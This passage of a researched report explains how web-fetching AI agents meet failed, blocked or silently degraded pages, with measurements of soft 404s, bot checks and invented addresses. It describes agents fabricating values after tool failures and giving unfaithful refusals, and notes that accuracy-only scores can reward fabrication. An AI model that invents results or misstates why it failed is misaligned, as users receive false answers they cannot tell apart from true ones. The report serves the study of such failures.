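# How Tool-Using AI Agents Handle Failed, Empty and Irrelevant Web Page Fetches

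## What happens between an agent's request for a page and its answer?

An AI agent is a language model that can repeatedly call tools, such as a search engine, and read their results before it answers. Agents that answer questions from the web usually have a search tool, which returns a list of addresses, and a fetch tool, which downloads the page at one address and returns its text. They need these tools because a model's knowledge stops at its training, while prices, timetables and news keep changing. The model works from the text that the fetch tool returns and never opens the page itself. A chain of programs turns the page into that text, and any of them can fail.

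Suppose a user asks an agent what an adult ticket to a small-town museum costs, and the museum lists its prices on a web page for visitors.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model first combines the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's question into one long text, the prompt. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a final message for the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, in principle hundreds of times, until the model generates a final message. Anthropic's *Agent loop* documentation describes the same cycle for its own coding agent, Claude Code.

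Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a bad tool result stays in the prompt at every later step, at least until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version. Bolin does not describe any stage that checks the result. The program appends whatever the tool returned, and the model's next output determines whether the agent relies on it, tries another page or gives up.

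For the museum question, the model's first useful output is a tool call, a short structured text containing the name of the fetch tool and the address of the visitor page. The address probably came from a search result, but a model can also write one from memory, and that page may never have existed. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation describes a tool that accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic added this rule to make it harder for an attacker to send private data out inside an address, but it also stops most invented addresses.

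### From the address to the server

The tool splits the address into the scheme (normally "https"), the host name that identifies the site, and the path that identifies the page. An address that is malformed or too long (Anthropic's limit is 250 characters) fails here, before any request leaves the machine.

The tool's rules can also end the attempt. *Fetch MCP Server*, the documentation for a fetch tool built on the Model Context Protocol (an open standard for connecting models to tools), lists two such rules. By default the tool refuses addresses on private networks, and it follows robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states which pages automated visitors should not visit. The museum's site may be working normally when this happens. The agent gets an error message, from which it can conclude only that this tool is not allowed to read this page.

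Next the tool looks up the host name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of servers. If the museum has let its domain lapse, the lookup finds no record, so the tool has no server to contact. The connection may also break, or the server may take longer to reply than the tool is set to wait. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026), which measured 10,307 fetches, used a 20-second limit for plain downloads. A variant of the Model Context Protocol tool, whose code Glama hosts, waits 30 seconds. None of these failures produces a status code, since no server replied, so the tool has to write its own error message. Zhang counts an address with no DNS record as dead, along with pages that the server reports missing, but a timeout doesn't show whether the page exists.

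### Status codes

If a server replies, the reply starts with a status code, a three-digit number that gives the outcome of the request. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 300s mean redirection to another address, those in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and those in the 500s mean a problem with the server. The meanings in the table follow the standard *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022) and, for 200, 429 and 503, MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference page for web developers.

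| Code | Official meaning | What it implies for the museum page |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The server has fetched the resource and sent it | Some text arrived |
| 301, 308 | The page has moved for good | The tool normally follows to the new address |
| 302, 307 | The page is temporarily at another address | The same, but the old address remains the right one |
| 401 Unauthorized | The request lacks valid credentials | The page sits behind a login |
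| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request and refuses it | The page may well exist |
| 404 Not Found | The server found no current page, or will not disclose that one exists | Probably missing, perhaps only for now |
| 410 Gone | The page is no longer available, probably for good | Deleted |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client has sent too many requests in a given time | No evidence about the page |
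| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or down for maintenance | No evidence about the page; a "Retry-After" line may give a waiting time |

Some of these codes are weaker evidence than their names suggest. A 404 does not show whether a page is missing temporarily or permanently, and the standard lets a server send 404 instead of 403 to hide the existence of a page it refuses to show. A server can also send a 403 for reasons unrelated to credentials. A common reason for agents is that the site blocks automated visitors, so Zhang groups 401, 403 and 429 together as "blocked". An agent that receives a 403 therefore has no reason to conclude that the museum publishes no prices.

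Redirects are a different problem because the agent may never learn of them. The tool follows them automatically and receives the status code of the last address in the chain. If the museum has deleted its visitor page and now redirects all old addresses to its homepage, the fetch returns a 200 and the text of the homepage.

That makes 200 the code that needs the most care. It records that the server sent something in reply to the request, and most of the time the something is the page. Zhang sorts the contents of 200 responses into seven types, of which only the first is the main content of the page. The server may instead have sent:

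- a block page, which denies access;
- a challenge, meaning a bot check or a picture puzzle;
- a shell, the frame of a page with its menus and footer but without the main content;
- an error page, or a different page such as the homepage;
- a placeholder on a parked domain, one that somebody has registered but does not use;
- a consent wall, where a cookie notice is all there is.

According to Zhang's automatic labels, about a fifth of the pages that a plain download received with status 200 were unusable, either for one of these reasons or because much of the content was missing. Some of these pages are easy to spot from their text. A soft 404, which is a missing page that the server answers with status 200, can be much harder to spot. If the server sends its homepage instead, the text looks normal, and the error can be detected only by comparing the page with the request.

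### From the page to the prompt

The server sends source code, which mixes the page's text with menus, styling instructions and scripts. A static fetch only downloads this source. A rendered fetch loads the page in a browser, which also runs the scripts, and on many sites the scripts load the content. If the museum's price list is loaded this way, a static fetch returns the page without the prices. Anthropic's tool does not support pages that scripts build this way, according to its documentation. Rendering would help, but it is slow. Zhang's median rendered fetch took 19.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median static fetch.

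Extraction then turns the source into text that the model can read. The Model Context Protocol tool converts it to Markdown, plain text with light formatting marks, and by default returns only the first 5,000 characters. The model must make another call to read further, or it will miss a ticket price 6,000 characters down. Clutter leaves even less room for content. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a set of tests of Anthropic's tools, reports that styling code had used up the entire content allowance in Claude Code, though the tests found no such code in the output of the separate tool that Anthropic offers to developers. Anthropic's tool also keeps copies of pages it has fetched before, so the text may be out of date.

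In the code that Glama hosts, the function raises an error if the status code is 400 or higher. If the code is lower, it passes an ordinary web page to the converter and returns the result. The function itself does not test whether that result resembles an article, a bot check or nothing at all, so a useless page may reach the agent.

Some tools also pass the converted text and the question to a second language model, which returns a summary or the relevant passages. Anthropic's tool has an optional variant in which the model writes code to filter the page before the text enters the prompt. Both methods save space in the prompt. But with a second model, the agent reads that model's output instead of the page. If the second model received only a bot check, it may accurately report that the text contains no ticket prices.

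Finally, the content that the tool returns to the agent, called the payload, enters the conversation as a message. After a successful fetch with Anthropic's tool, the message contains the address, the text and the time of retrieval. After a failed fetch, it contains an error code. According to a Japanese version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude sees the error and continues its turn. A single code covers HTTP errors in general, so a deleted page and an overloaded server may look the same to the agent. When a fetch fails, the Model Context Protocol tool marks the message as an error and gives the reason in words.

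### Signalled and silent tool failures

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, give this a formal shape. Write q for the user's query and z for the payload. Let V(q, z) equal 1 when the payload holds sound data from which the agent can answer q, and 0 when it does not. Any z that scores 0 is a failed payload for that query. A tool failure is then

- **signalled** if V(q, z) = 0 and the tool's response reports that the call did not succeed, for example with an error status or a timeout message;
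- **silent** if V(q, z) = 0 and the tool's response reports success.

A 404 that reaches the agent as an error is a signalled failure. The bot check with status 200 and the shell are silent failures. Whether a failure is silent depends on the whole chain, not just the web server. A poorly designed tool can catch a 503 and return empty text marked as a success, while a better one can recognise a bot check and return an error.

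Whether a page is valid here depends on the query. The top half of the museum's page may be valid for a question about opening hours and invalid for one about prices. Zhang, by contrast, judges whether a page is unusable without considering the question. The criteria are the type of page and, where both clients received real content, whether the static text keeps at least half of what the browser showed. A page can therefore pass Zhang's test and still lack the information the user needs.

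The formula's conditions can also be met when no tool has failed. If the visitor page loads completely but does not mention prices, V(q, z) = 0 and the response is still marked as a success. Sethi and colleagues exclude this case by studying only queries whose answer the tool should have supplied, and "silent tool failure" is best reserved for cases where the tool should have supplied the answer and did not. On the open web, the agent often cannot tell whether the page lacks a price or failed to load, and the two situations call for different answers. "The museum's page does not give a price" is true and useful if the page loaded, but false, or at best true by luck, if it did not.

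### Three outcomes, and a score that merges two of them

For most purposes, the agent's final answer is one of three types. A correct answer gives the right price, taken from a valid payload. In an honest failure report, the agent says it could not obtain the price and gives the true reason, such as a page that did not load. In a fabrication, the agent states a value or finding that the tools did not supply.

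Sethi and colleagues count more than invented numbers as fabrication. In their example, a tool asked for a bank balance returns the garbled value "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". An agent fabricates if it replies "The current balance is $4,182.30", but also if it reports "#Zx!!" as the balance. They also count reading missing data as zero or "none". In the museum's case, that would mean reporting free admission because the price field was empty.

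Their scheme has two further labels for responses to a failed tool. A hedged answer passes on a value with a warning that it may be wrong. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but misleads the user about why, for instance by saying that the agent can't look up balances when it has a tool for that.

Most tests of tool-using agents do not record these differences. Sethi and colleagues point out that the established benchmarks score whether the agent planned well, called the right tool and reached the right answer. An honest failure report and a wrong invented value both count as failing to reach the right answer. For example, two agents might each be asked for 100 prices and correctly answer the 80 questions whose pages arrive intact. If one agent reports failures for the other 20 and the other invents wrong prices, both score 80%, but the second agent's user has 20 false prices mixed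 in with 80 true ones and cannot tell which are which.

In practice, an accuracy-only score can favour fabrication over an honest failure report. If a made-up value has probability p of being right, perhaps because the model remembers last year's price, a fabrication scores p on average and an honest failure report scores 0. Sethi and colleagues remove this effect by making every account, product and patient in their test fictional, so the model has nothing to remember. They also score tool failures separately, measuring the share of those trials that end in a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. An honest failure report counts as correct behaviour even though it supplies no value.

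## How often does a fetch fail, and how often does the failure look like success?

In October 2026 Zhang requested 7,293 web pages with a static fetch, and 60.2% of them returned status 200. According to Zhang's automatic labels, 20.9% of those 200 responses were unusable. Overall, about 48% of the pages were usable, about 40% failed with an explicit sign such as an error status or a timeout, and about 13% failed while appearing to succeed, which is roughly one in four of all failures.

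That ratio depends on which pages Zhang chose and how the labels work.

### How Zhang measured it

The pages came from six populations. Three are bands of Tranco, a public ranking of popular websites. Zhang took the homepage and one random link from each site. Two more contain pages that should be easy for language models to read. One has pages linked from llms.txt files, which sites use to list pages for models, and the other has pages on popular sites that send Markdown on request. The largest population is 4,795 pages cited as sources in ExpertQA, a collection of experts' questions with AI-written answers whose claims experts checked.

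Zhang also requested two random addresses on each of 1,507 sites to see how servers respond when a page is missing. These 3,014 addresses, which almost certainly did not exist, bring the total to 10,307.

Every page got a static fetch and a rendered fetch. The rendered client loaded the page in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, waited up to eight seconds for network traffic to stop, and saved the visible text. Both clients identified themselves as ordinary desktop Chrome, and neither tried to solve bot checks. They followed robots.txt, but still tried a page if the request for robots.txt got no response.

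A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then sorted the 200 responses into the seven types listed earlier. It worked from the address, the title and the first 3,000 characters of text. These types miss a page that arrives with half its content gone, so Zhang added a measure called retention. Let s be the share of the rendered page's sentences that also appear in the static text, and n the share of its numeric facts. Retention is their average:

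r = (s + n) / 2

If the page has only sentences or only numbers, r is the share for that one kind. A page that both clients received as content counts as unusable if r is below 0.5. A 200 response to one of the random addresses always counts as unusable. If the rendered fetch did not obtain the content, a static response classified as content passes because there is nothing to compare it with.

Suppose the static fetch of the museum's visitor page keeps 75% of the sentences but only 10% of the numbers, because a script loads the price table. Then r = 0.425 and the page fails. If the fetch kept every sentence but no numbers, r would be 0.5 and the page would pass, though it would be useless for a question about prices. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the unusable share of 200 pages only from 20.0% to 23.5%.

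### What came back

| Population | Pages | Returned 200 | Unusable, as a share of the 200s | Refused (401, 403 or 429) | Sites answering a random address with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in llms.txt files | 595 | 90.6% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Top 10,000 sites | 631 | 69.4% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| Markdown-serving sites | 186 | 91.4% | 17.1% | 3.8% | 17.3% |
| Ranks 10,001 to 100,000 | 622 | 66.1% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
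| Ranks 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 464 | 71.1% | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| Sources cited in ExpertQA | 4,795 | 52.1% | 23.2% | 25.7% | not tested |
| All | 7,293 | 60.2% | 20.9% | 21.5% | 13.1% |

The ExpertQA sources make up two thirds of the pages, so they largely determine the bottom row. Without them, the table implies that about 76% of the remaining pages returned 200, about 18% of those were unusable, and about 13% of the remaining pages refused the request. The llms.txt links did best partly because Zhang used only sites whose links an earlier survey had recorded as working. The top 10,000 sites by popularity had the highest share of unusable 200s.

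All the fetches ran from one location between 19 and 21 October 2026. Block and challenge rates vary with the client, its network address and the date, so Zhang expects the same types of failure elsewhere, but at different rates. An agent running from another data centre could have noticeably fewer or more failed fetches.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Zhang had a different model, Anthropic's Claude, review 300 responses from the test split, the fifth of the data reserved for testing detection methods. Claude did not see the first model's labels. The sample deliberately overrepresented responses that the first model had labelled unusable, so Zhang weighted each response by how many others it stood for. The first model labelled 25.5% of the pages with HTTP status 200 in the test split unusable. Based on Claude's review, the estimate was 20.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3%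 to 27.7%.

The estimate fell because the first model wrongly flagged more usable responses than it missed unusable ones. It caught 96% of the responses that the reviewer judged unusable, but about a third of all the responses it flagged were fine.

The 20.0% corrects the test split's automatic figure of 25.5%, not the 20.9% for all pages. Zhang kept all pages from one domain in the same split, and all 36 pages from the scientific publisher MDPI, 35 of them unusable, happened to fall in the test split. Without them, the test split's automatic figure would be 22.7%. If the automatic labels overcount unusable pages by the same proportion everywhere, the true share for all pages is nearer 16% than 21%, though the confidence interval includes both.

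As a further check, Zhang labelled 60 of the reviewed pages by hand, again without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with Claude on 47 of the 57 that could be decided. Zhang and Claude then discussed the ten disagreements and settled all of them in Claude's favour. Six are reasonably explained by Zhang having judged the rendered page or the live site instead of the static text. But because Claude took part in the discussion of its own labels, the initial agreement of 47 out of 57 is a better guide to their reliability.

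### Pages that need scripts

Pages that need scripts to load their content were the largest group of unusable 200 responses in all three Tranco bands. Most were shells, such as a product listing that contained only the word "Loading" or a sports page without the scores.

The 20.9% figure understates how common partial loss is. When both clients received content, the static text usually kept nearly all of it, with a median retention of 0.985. But 17.3% of these pages lost more than a tenth of their sentences and numbers, and only 2.3% fell below the 0.5 threshold. The other 15% count as usable, but whether they are depends on what is missing.

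Rendering helps with this, though less than one might hope. It recovered the main content for 75% of the shells. Among pages where the rendered fetch obtained the main content, the static response was unusable for 11.4%. The reverse also happened: for 6.5% of the pages that a static fetch obtained properly, the rendered fetch did not, usually because rendering failed or because the site sent the automated browser a block page, a shell or a consent notice. Zhang also compared some rendered texts with what an ordinary desktop browser showed, and content was missing from 3 of 47. (Rendering only when a quick check of the static text suggests trouble is a matter for the later section on safeguards.)

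### Refusals

Explicit refusals occurred on 21.5% of all pages, making them more common than silent failures. Most such refusals are aimed at automation. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) loaded the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites with four browser configurations and counted a 403, 429 or 503 response as a block. Chromium without a visible window was blocked on 15.2% of sites, compared with about 7% for Chromium with a window and for both versions of Firefox.

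The gap came largely from the name Chromium sends the server in its windowless mode, "HeadlessChrome". Gundelach and colleagues changed the name to "Chrome" and revisited the sites that had refused only the windowless configuration. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 now let the browser in. Whether an agent can read a page may therefore depend on a default setting in its fetch tool that the agent cannot detect.

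They attribute 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection. For 59% they recognised a protection company's page, and another 23% blocked only some of the four configurations, which suggests that the site was reacting to the browser. The remaining 18% may have had other reasons, such as the visitor's country or a badly configured server. Blocking depended much more on the company that delivers the site than on the site's popularity. Cloudflare, which screens and delivers traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, blocked at least one configuration on 37% of its sites in the sample. Akamai did so on 26% of its sites, nearly always with a generic error page that looks like an ordinary server fault.

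Failure rates measured on homepages probably understate the problem for some tools. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, followed links within 2,000 popular sites. On sites where each crawler recorded at least six pages, Chromium controlled by the standard program Playwright was refused on 0.2% of first pages but 10.4% of the next five. Switching to Patchright, a harder-to-detect version of Playwright, removed most of this increase. Refusals did not increase for two AI agents that ran on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B and controlled their browsers by other means. The 26 human participants were refused on at most 0.4% of inner pages. A ticket price is usually on an inner page, so how the browser is controlled matters more than a homepage test would show.

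Those agents looked like ordinary browsers, and agents that identify themselves honestly seem to fare much worse. Since April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) has published the status codes that AI bots receive, and Elbeyoglu (2026) analysed them for an SEO company in *AI Bot Traffic by Country*. In October, 17.1% of AI-bot requests got a 403, up from 9.6% in July. Bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked a question, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, received a 200 for only 24.4% of their requests. They got a 403 for 34.9%, and another 18.9% led to pages that did not exist. Google's search crawler got a 403 for 3.7% of its requests.

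These numbers have limitations. Cloudflare identifies bots by the name they give, so some of the refused requests come from impostors. The data count requests rather than sites, which gives busy sites more weight. From late September, the figures for six countries moved almost identically, probably because of a single large source of traffic. Without those countries, the overall 403 share in October is 13.3%. Elbeyoglu left those countries out of the figures for types of bot. The upward trend holds despite these limitations. TechnologyChecker, using the same Cloudflare service, puts the 403 share at 5.98% for the third quarter of 2025 and 13.47% for the third quarter of 2026.

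Cloudflare's defaults may raise it further. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, July 2026) announced that from 15 September the company would block agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its service. *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* (Lacsina) reported that the rules started that day. Two weeks later, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company had since dropped its plan to block Google's crawler on sites that refuse AI training. The agent default covers only new domains, so it can hardly explain much of the rise between July and October.

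Some sites block visitors from certain countries. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) identified 524 websites that used Cloudflare to do this and returned a 403 error. Another site displayed a message that its content was "not available in your country due to GDPR", the EU's data protection law. An agent's request usually comes from its operator's data centre, so the agent may be blocked from a page the user could open, or reach one the user could not.

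### Bot checks that return 200

Gundelach and colleagues state that their method does not cover degraded content returned with status 200. Zhang's labels cover some of this content. Among the 4,560 static responses with status 200, including those to random addresses, the labelling model found 159 challenges and 83 block pages. In the ExpertQA sources, these two types made up 8.2% of the responses with status 200, and two thirds of them came from four hosts: Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer. An agent that answers medical or scientific questions will encounter such pages often, while one that looks up museum prices may rarely do so.

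Sometimes the misleading status is deliberate. Anubis, a bot filter that site owners can put in front of their servers, sends its challenge and denial pages with status 200 by default "to deceive scrapers", according to its documentation. Techug's Chinese version of the documentation, *防 AI 网页爬虫工具 Anubis 安装配置中文文档*, adds that AI scrapers keep requesting a page until they get a 200. Owners can switch to 403 and 429, which would signal the failure, but they have an incentive not to. In one mode, the visitor's browser has to run a script that solves a mathematical puzzle. A static fetch can't run scripts, so it never gets past the challenge page.

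A 200 from a rendered client doesn't prove that the fetch succeeded either. Zhang's rendered client received a 200 for 43.5% of the pages that refused the static client. Some of these must have been real pages, but others may have been challenges or shells, so switching to a browser can replace an accurate 403 with a misleading 200.

### Missing pages, parked domains and consent walls

Soft 404s are an old problem. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, which checked links in 2004 and 2005, treated an empty page with status 200 as inaccessible but did not test for soft 404s. According to Zhang, Bar-Yossef and colleagues had already introduced a test in 2004 and found that about 29% of the dead links in their sample were soft 404s.

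The test for a soft 404 requests a second, made-up address on the same site. If the server returns a 404, the site reports missing pages properly, and a 200 for the original address is probably not a soft 404. If the made-up address also returns a 200, with nearly the same text as the original, the original page is probably missing too. *An Evaluation of Link Neighborhood Lexical Signatures to Rediscover Missing Web Pages* (2011) used a version of this test that required a similarity above 0.9. *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (2015) used a threshold of 93% and also tested for "soft" 401s and 403s, which are pages behind a login that the server sends with status 200.

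In Zhang's data, 13.1% of the sites that answered the random address did so with a 200. Prieto and colleagues (2013) found that 7.35% of servers did this, but their sample was different, so the two figures don't establish a rise. An agent gets a soft 404 only when it requests a missing page on such a site, for instance through an outdated link or an address that a model has invented, so 13.1% is not the share of an agent's fetches that return one.

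Of the 172 soft 404s that Zhang examined, the labelling model classified 98 as an error or a different page, 32 as shells and 28 as content. Forty-two had redirected to the site's root address, so checking for that redirect would miss the other 130.

Only 27 of the 4,560 responses were parked domains, and 21 were consent walls. The random-address test cannot detect a parked domain. The frequency of consent walls probably depends on the visitor's location. Sakib and colleagues note that cookie banners are less common for visitors in the United States than in the EU.

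Counting only error codes also underestimates link rot, the gradual disappearance of linked pages, because it misses soft 404s and parked domains that return a 200. Pew Research Center's 2024 report used this method to find that 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later, and Pew calls this the most conservative estimate. Zhang found that 11.8% of the ExpertQA sources were dead by status code, and 16.0% after adding 200 responses that were error pages, different pages or parked domains. About a quarter of the lost pages therefore returned a 200, close to the 29% from 2004, although the two studies define a lost page somewhat differently.

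### Decoy pages

A site can also answer with a page written to mislead the crawler. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a system built to stop crawlers "without letting them know they've been thwarted", because blocking a bot alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. When a site's owner has switched the feature on and Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling, it inserts hidden links in the page that lead to a series of pages a language model wrote in advance. A person never sees the links, so any visitor several pages deep is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses the visit to improve its bot detection.

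A developer had already presented a similar tool, Nepenthes, in January 2025, according to heise online's *AI labyrinth to ward off unwanted bots*. Cloudflare still offered its version in August 2026, according to its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*.

An agent that fetches one known address is in little danger, because the page it requested is still the real one. An agent that also picks links out of the page's source is more exposed. If it followed one to a decoy, it would receive a fluent article with status 200 and no sign of an error, and a check for short text or for phrases like "verify you are human" would find nothing. Cloudflare says it bases the decoys on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, so the text is more likely to be irrelevant than false. Other makers of decoys may not do the same. Cloudflare gives no figure for how often agents working for a user reach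 these pages, and Zhang's seven types have no separate category for them.

### How a false success distorts other measurements

Zhang used the ExpertQA sources to show what happens when a program takes every 200 at face value. The question was how many citations have silently drifted, meaning that the page still loads but no longer supports the claim that cites it. ExpertQA supplies 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited address, each with the passage that served as evidence in 2023. A language model, the same one that had labelled the pages, judged whether the 2023 passage supported the claim and whether the current page still did. The drift rate is

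(pairs where the 2023 passage supports the claim and the current text does not) / (pairs where the 2023 passage supports the claim and the current page counts as readable)

If every HTTP 200 response counts as readable, the drift rate is 21.9%, because the judge found no support in the current text of 274 of the 1,254 pairs. But nearly four fifths of that apparent drift, 217 pairs, came from responses that the automatic labels marked as unusable. Of these, 96 were error pages, different pages or parked domains, 73 were block pages or challenges, and 48 were shells or incomplete pages. Removing all unusable responses leaves 57 drifted pairs out of 981, or 5.8%.

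Both rates depend on the AI judge, which saw only the 4,000 characters of the current page that shared the most words with the claim and the old passage. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, or the judge misread a paraphrase, the pair counted as drift. Zhang warns that such errors may not cancel out, because the judge saw different sets of pages for the two calculations. The errors probably matter more for the 5.8%, which rests on only 57 pairs, than for the gap between the two rates, because it is easy to tell that a bot check does not support a claim about medicine.

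The labels also add some uncertainty. Removing the responses labelled unusable excluded 273 pairs, but the judge had found support for the claim in 56 of them. Those pages were evidently good enough for this purpose, which fits the earlier finding that the labelling model flags too many pages.

The error can change which system looks worst. ExpertQA's answers came from several systems, which drew their sources either from Google or from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. Some searched before writing the answer, and others added sources afterwards. Counting every 200, the system that searched Sphere first had the highest drift, at 33.3%, followed by the one that added Sphere sources afterwards, at 30.1%. With unusable pages removed, the order reverses, at 6.2% and 10.3% respectively. The new order is not reliable either, because each system had at most 26 drifted pairs by the stricter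 count, but the original ranking partly reflected how easily Zhang's client could download each system's sources.

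## What happens when the web address or the query is malformed?

Failures can also come from the agent's own request, not just from the server or the tool. A mistake near the start of an address usually produces an error message, while a mistake near the end more often returns a normal-looking page that answers a different request.

### How an agent comes to request a bad address

Agents invent some of the bad addresses they request. A model trained on many museum websites can write a plausible path such as /visit/tickets without having seen a link to it. Agents also build addresses on purpose, because an address that contains the right filters replaces a long series of clicks. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a browser agent that takes this shortcut, and reports that its most common failure is making up addresses with several filters. The agent lands on an empty page or one with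 the wrong scope, and if it doesn't notice, it may confidently report a false result.

Other bad addresses were valid until they were shortened or misread. Websites often shorten long links on the screen with an ellipsis, and a tool that limits page length can cut the text off in the middle of a link. A poorly written program can also misread punctuation in an address. For example, Wikipedia's address for the planet Mercury ends in a closing bracket, which the program may mistake for the end of the link and drop.

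Relative links leave out part of the address, which has to be filled in from the address of the page they appear on. If the museum's page at /visit/ links to "prices", a browser opens /visit/prices. If the page's address is /visit, without the final slash, the same link leads to /prices. Some extraction programs complete such links, while others pass them on unchanged, and the model has to complete them.

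Special characters can change an address without making it invalid. The sign "&" separates the parameters at the end of an address, but it normally appears in a page's source code as "&amp;amp;". A model that copies the link from the source may therefore send a parameter named "amp;lang" instead of "lang", and the server will probably ignore it. An address may also be correctly written but out of date, because it comes from the model's training data or from a page that nobody has updated.

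### One address, part by part

Suppose the correct address is the scheme "https" followed by `museum.example/visit/prices?visitor=adult&lang=en#groups`.

| Part | In the example | Typical error | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | htps | The tool rejects the address and sends nothing |
| Host | museum.example | musuem.example | DNS has no record, so the tool reports an error |
| Path | /visit/prices | /visit/tickets | A 404, or on some sites a soft 404 |
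| Query string | visitor=adult&lang=en | visitor=grownup | Often a 200 with an unfiltered page or an empty list |
| Fragment | groups | group | The normal page, since clients do not send this part to the server |

If a host name is misspelt and somebody has registered the misspelling, the agent gets a parked page or an unrelated site. A wrong fragment is usually harmless because it only marks a position on the page, but some sites' scripts use the fragment to choose the content.

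The query string is the riskiest part of a web address. Each site defines its own parameters and accepted values, and many sites ignore anything else. If an agent requests the adult price with "visitor=grownup" and a museum's site ignores it, the site may show its default price, perhaps the one for children. Because the page shows a real price from the right museum, the agent has little evidence of the error.

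### Invented and dead addresses in models' answers

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025, built by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had probably never existed. In a second test, on ExpertQA questions, the share of dead addresses was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

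To check whether an address was dead, the researchers first requested only the status from the server, then made a normal request if the server rejected the first one. They counted an address as dead if it returned an error code, failed to connect or timed out. The exception was a 403 error, which usually means that the site blocks bots. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they classified addresses with no copy as invented.

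This method can both undercount and overcount invented addresses. It treats a soft 404 as a live page, and it treats a real page that the archive never copied as invented. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but the second error raises those figures.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked the links in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It counted an address as invented only if the server returned a 404 or 410 and the Wayback Machine had no copy. It classed blocks, timeouts and server errors as "unknown". Among the links that the systems cited from their own search results, this test labelled 2.00% as invented for ChatGPT, 1.73% for DeepSeek, 1.11% for Claude and 0.26% for Grok.

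But the search tool had returned these addresses, so the models presumably did not invent them. Most were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them. The rate was lower, at 0.97%, among the 8,930 addresses ChatGPT cited that were not in its search results.

A false-alarm rate of 1% or 2% could explain a good part of the 3.0% that Rao and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but little of the 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode. Gemini's deep research mode is also the main reason for their finding that research agents invent more addresses than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%), because it supplied nearly three quarters of the research agents' addresses. OpenAI's deep research agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

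Both studies looked at addresses in finished answers. An agent may cite an address it never tried to open, so neither study shows how often agents try to fetch invented pages.

Models can correct many of these citations if they have a tool that runs the same check. Rao and colleagues gave one to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before correction, 4.9% to 16.0% of the addresses were dead. Afterward, 0.4% to 1.8% still looked invented, though the check was inconclusive for another 10% to 20%. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

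### Which addresses fetch tools accept

Anthropic's tool accepts only addresses that are already in the conversation, whether from the user, earlier searches and fetches, or the output of tools that the developer runs. It rejects an address that the agent guesses, even if the guess is correct. A newer version of Anthropic's documentation lists separate error codes for an address that has not appeared before and for a malformed one, so the agent can distinguish both errors from a missing page.

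The rule does not help if a search result is out of date or the user mistyped the address. It may also prevent sensible repairs, such as completing a cut-off link.

OpenAI uses a different test. According to its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if that exact address is in an index of public pages, compiled by a crawler with no access to conversations. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the same safeguard covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the company's research agent. Like Anthropic, OpenAI aims to protect private data, but the test should also block most invented addresses, since a crawler is unlikely to have recorded a page that never existed. It can also block a real page that the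 crawler has not found, which is more likely for a small-town museum than for a national newspaper.

Google's *URL context*, the documentation for the fetch tool in its Gemini models, mentions no such restriction. The tool first looks for the page in Google's index and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy. It reports a retrieval status for each address. An indexed copy can let a fetch succeed when the live page is down, but Google warns that the copy may be out of date. A page showing last year's ticket price would still be reported as a successful retrieval.

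### A valid request that the service misreads

Many agents also query services through an API, an interface for programs. The agent fills in parameters, such as a job title or a company size, and receives a list of records. These parameters can contain the same kinds of errors as a query string.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made four calls to a commercial service for finding people by their jobs. The service writes the range from 51 to 200 employees as "51,200". All four calls returned status 200 with no error message.

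| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
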